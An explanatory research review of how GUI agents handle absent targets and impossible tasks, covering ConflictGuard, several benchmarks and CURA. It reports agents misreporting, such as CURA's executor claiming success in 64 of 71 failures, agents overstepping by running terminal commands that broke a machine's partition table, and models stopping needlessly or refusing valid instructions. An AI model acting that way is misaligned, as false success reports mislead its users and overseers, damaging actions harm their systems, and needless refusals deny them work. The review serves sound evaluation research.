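| Model | Help given | Ordinary | Contradicts itself | Conflicts with screen |
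|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | None | 77.6% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Prompt and switch | 76.8% | 46.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 74.2% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Prompt | 73.2% | 39.4% | 42.2% |
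| Qwen3-VL-8B | Prompt and switch | 70.8% | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Fine-tuning | 71.6% | 88.9% | 48.6% |

Without extra prompting, GPT-5 almost never stopped when given a conflicting instruction. About three-quarters of the time, it took the same type of action that the original, valid instruction had called for. Adding a short prompt to check the instruction against the screen raised its success on screen conflicts from 1.1% to 48.4%, without reducing its success on ordinary instructions. GPT-5 could evidently detect many of these conflicts but didn't look for them, or didn't act on them, unless prompted.

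The "switch" is the hidden-state method described earlier, which Huang and colleagues call ConflictGuard when they combine it with the prompt. It works without any training of the model. They calculate one conflict direction for each kind of conflict, from 300 pairs of instructions, and find the direction of the nudge, v, by comparing the model's hidden states when its answer ends the task and when its answer is a click. The software then changes a hidden state h to

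h′ = h + mαv

where α is the strength of the nudge, and m is 1 if either conflict direction triggers the switch and 0 otherwise. The nudge is easy to overdo. When the researchers applied it to a wider range of layers, Qwen3-VL-8B repeated the same sentences about a contradiction without finishing its answer.

Fine-tuning did better than ConflictGuard on self-contradictory instructions but worse on screen conflicts. It also generalized less well to the near-misses in VenusBench-GD, where the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B refused 52.3%. Huang and colleagues compare this with 86.2% for ConflictGuard, but that figure matches their result for the 32B model. With ConflictGuard, the 8B model refused 73.2%, still well above its rate with fine-tuning.

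They also tested whether odd wording reveals the conflicts. A simple classifier that used only the instruction's text, not the screenshot, reached 22.3% on screen conflicts, compared with 71.2% for ConflictGuard. Wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain, though a more capable classifier might find clues that this one missed.

The small losses on ordinary instructions are harder to interpret because the test accepts imprecise clicks. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, a click up to 151 pixels to the left or right of the reference point still counts as correct. If the nudge made clicks slightly less accurate, these scores might not show it.

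### When the target is there but hidden

An example that Huang and colleagues present as a success shows the danger of stopping too soon. The instruction was to click the "Returns Accepted" tab in a shopping app, but a dialog about resetting the filters covered the page. Without ConflictGuard, UI-Venus-1.5-8B tried to click the option behind the dialog. With it, the model wrote that it needed to close the dialog by clicking Cancel and then ended the task, though most users would have wanted it to click Cancel.

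The $500 item raises a similar problem. A shopper who saw one item for $842.03 would probably scroll before giving up, but the test counts a scroll as a failure. On screen conflicts, about 24% of GPT-5's unaided responses were neither a correct stop nor the type of action in the original instruction. Some of these may have been sensible attempts to explore.

Kim and colleagues presented the Interactive GUI Grounding benchmark at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Every target in it exists, so it tests whether a model can find an element rather than whether it can recognise that one is absent. The tasks run in 16 imitations of familiar applications, such as Gmail and Figma. A model can scroll, move the pointer, drag, wait or click, and has eight actions to hit the target. A wrong click may change the screen, but the attempt continues.

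| Obstacle | What the model must do | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is off the visible page | Scroll | 15.0% | 86.2% |
| Target is in a closed menu, tab or panel | Open it | 26.0% | 87.5% |
| Pop-up covers the target | Dismiss it | 56.6% | 98.1% |
| Target looks like its neighbours | Hover to see labels | 22.5% | 86.5% |
| Target is not yet active | Wait | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Target is in a rotating display | Wait or use the controls | 25.9% | 37.9% |
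| Movable object covers the target | Drag it aside | 1.7% | 40.0% |

An agent that treated "not on this screen" as the end of the task would fail whenever the target starts out of view. But guessing fails too. Qwen3-VL failed 247 tasks that required scrolling, and in 207 of them it never scrolled.

A crude program did much better at finding off-screen targets. It scrolled the centre of the page in fixed steps, without using the instruction, and brought 68.8% of the targets into view. When Kim and colleagues revealed the targets for Qwen3-VL, it clicked 81.9% of them correctly. If both figures held for the scrolling tasks, a system that scrolled after every refusal would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 15.0% for Qwen3-VL alone. This estimate assumes that the model keeps refusing until the target appears, which most grounding models can't yet do, but it shows how useful even a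 bare refusal could be to an agent that responds by looking further.

A failed search is also evidence that the target doesn't exist. Suppose a button is equally likely to be off-screen or nonexistent. If scrolling finds 68.8% of off-screen buttons but not this one, the chance that it exists falls from 50% to about 24%. The planner could then try a menu or tell the user.

Training can make a model more likely to explore before it clicks. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning that deducted 0.03 points for each action and a further 0.65 for a click on the wrong element, about the same penalty as for 22 actions. Fine-tuning on demonstrations and this reinforcement learning together raised Qwen3-VL's success on 120 held-out tasks from 40.0% to 59.2%. However, every training task had a target, so training did not teach the model when to stop searching.

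Huang and colleagues come closest to testing that decision, with 50 longer tasks in which the conflict appears only after several steps. In one, the user wants a square canvas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in a drawing app, but the only square option is 1,920 by 1,920. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote that the requested size wasn't listed, then chose the larger square anyway. It stopped correctly in 1 of the 50 tasks without help, 6 with the prompt and 18 with ConflictGuard. The fine-tuned version stopped correctly in only 1. On 50 ordinary long tasks, the overall averages imply that ConflictGuard lowered its success rate only from 50% to 48%.

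### How does OSWorld score impossible tasks?

Of the original 369 desktop tasks in *OSWorld*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 30 are deliberately impossible. They came from real users' questions about features that developers had withdrawn or that never existed. An agent can end a task with DONE or FAIL. On an impossible task, it scores 1 for FAIL and 0 for anything else.

A program that answered FAIL immediately would therefore score 8.1% on the original benchmark, not far below the 12.2% of the best agent at the time. The impossible tasks are unevenly spread. In the 198-task subset that *AnyAct* (2026) uses, they make up 10 of the 26 tasks for the image editor GIMP, so the same program would score 38% on those 26.

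It isn't always clear which tasks are impossible. XLANG, the University of Hong Kong laboratory that maintains OSWorld, gives the example that an agent can download an image, but not within GIMP. Some of the original instructions didn't make this distinction clear. The research organisation Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld tasks. It also found that roughly 10% depend on live websites, so a feasible task can become impossible when a site changes, even though the agent is still scored on completing it.

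Most published results give only a total, but *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports the impossible tasks separately. Its agent uses Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus in three roles. A feasibility check first inspects files and windows and searches the web, without changing anything. A planner then writes a plan, and an executor carries it out in up to 100 steps.

In the current 361-task version, the feasibility check refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks (74%) and none of the 334 feasible ones. With so few impossible tasks, the true refusal rate for them could be from about 55% to 87%. The false refusal rate is probably below about 1%.

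The executor could also declare failure, but it never did in about 9,100 calls, so the seven impossible tasks that passed the check must all have scored zero. In 64 of its 71 failures, the agent ended by claiming success. In one failed run, the executor wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported that it was done.

The same model often refused when asked to judge feasibility but never when asked to act. This is good evidence that the role matters, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The executor received only the seven impossible tasks that the check had missed, which were probably the hardest to recognise. The check also had time to investigate, which a grounding model given one screenshot does not have.

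### Has anyone measured the harm?

Researchers warn of plausible dangers when an agent clicks even though its target is absent, but no published study or developer's report appears to have measured the resulting harm or how often it occurs in ordinary use.

The closest evidence concerns whole tasks. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 30 tasks with contradictory or impossible goals. On average, the models showed an intention to proceed anyway in 87.4% of the tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 28.9%. The second figure is lower partly because nearly half of the tasks can't be completed.

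In the most serious example, the user makes an impossible request for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space that the system uses as extra memory). After failing in the graphical interface, agents turned to terminal commands that sometimes damaged the virtual machine's partition table and left the machine unable to start. The damage came from these commands rather than from a click on a missing button.

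These rates don't show how often agents cause trouble in normal use either, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour. A language model also judged the results, though it agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs by one model.

A developer could measure the harm directly by searching an agent's records for clicks whose named target wasn't on the screen, then sorting them by outcome: no effect, an error the agent corrected, an error a person had to correct, or permanent loss.

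### Which component should detect the absence?

One view is that the planner should handle missing elements. Only the planner has the user's goal and the history, so only it can judge whether to search further, accept a substitute or give up. The feasibility check in *CURA* supports this view, since a general model with access to files and the web caught most impossible tasks without refusing any feasible ones. If the planner handled missing elements reliably, developers could also keep using grounding models that always point to a location, and avoid the loss of accuracy that refusal training sometimes causes.

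The opposing view is that the planner is often the source of the error. In the invoice example, it named a Download button that wasn't there, and it may well repeat the mistake when it processes the next screenshot. The grounding model examines the screen for every click, before the click changes anything. A check at the start of a task can't catch a button that the planner invents at step 12 of a feasible task. LookAgain and UI-Venus-1.5 show that developers can train grounding models to refuse most near-misses. The executor in *CURA* shows that a capable model can report failure poorly once it has started to act.

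False refusals are the main difficulty for the second view, because they accumulate over a task. Kwak and colleagues' feasibility check wrongly refused 3.3% of valid instructions. If an agent ran that check before each of 30 clicks and the errors were independent, 63% of tasks would include at least one false refusal. These refusals would be disastrous if each one ended the task, but tolerable if the planner looked again or rephrased the instruction. They wouldn't accumulate if the check ran only once per task.

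The two views are therefore more compatible than they seem. The grounding model is better placed to report that nothing on the screen matches, and the planner is better placed to decide what to do next. This arrangement depends on the planner acting on the report, and there is little evidence that current planners would.

Nobody appears to have tested how a grounding model's ability to refuse affects a complete agent. Han and colleagues replaced one grounding model with another under the same planner, Claude Opus 4.5, and the OSWorld score rose from 74.9% to 76.3%, but they don't report how often either model refused. A direct test would keep the planner fixed and compare two versions of one grounding model that are equally accurate on valid targets, only one of which can refuse. The tasks should include visible, hidden and nonexistent targets, and the results should count completed tasks,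 wrong clicks and needless stops separately. Repeating the test with a planner told how to respond to a refusal would show whether any remaining failures came from what the grounding model reported or from how the planner responded.
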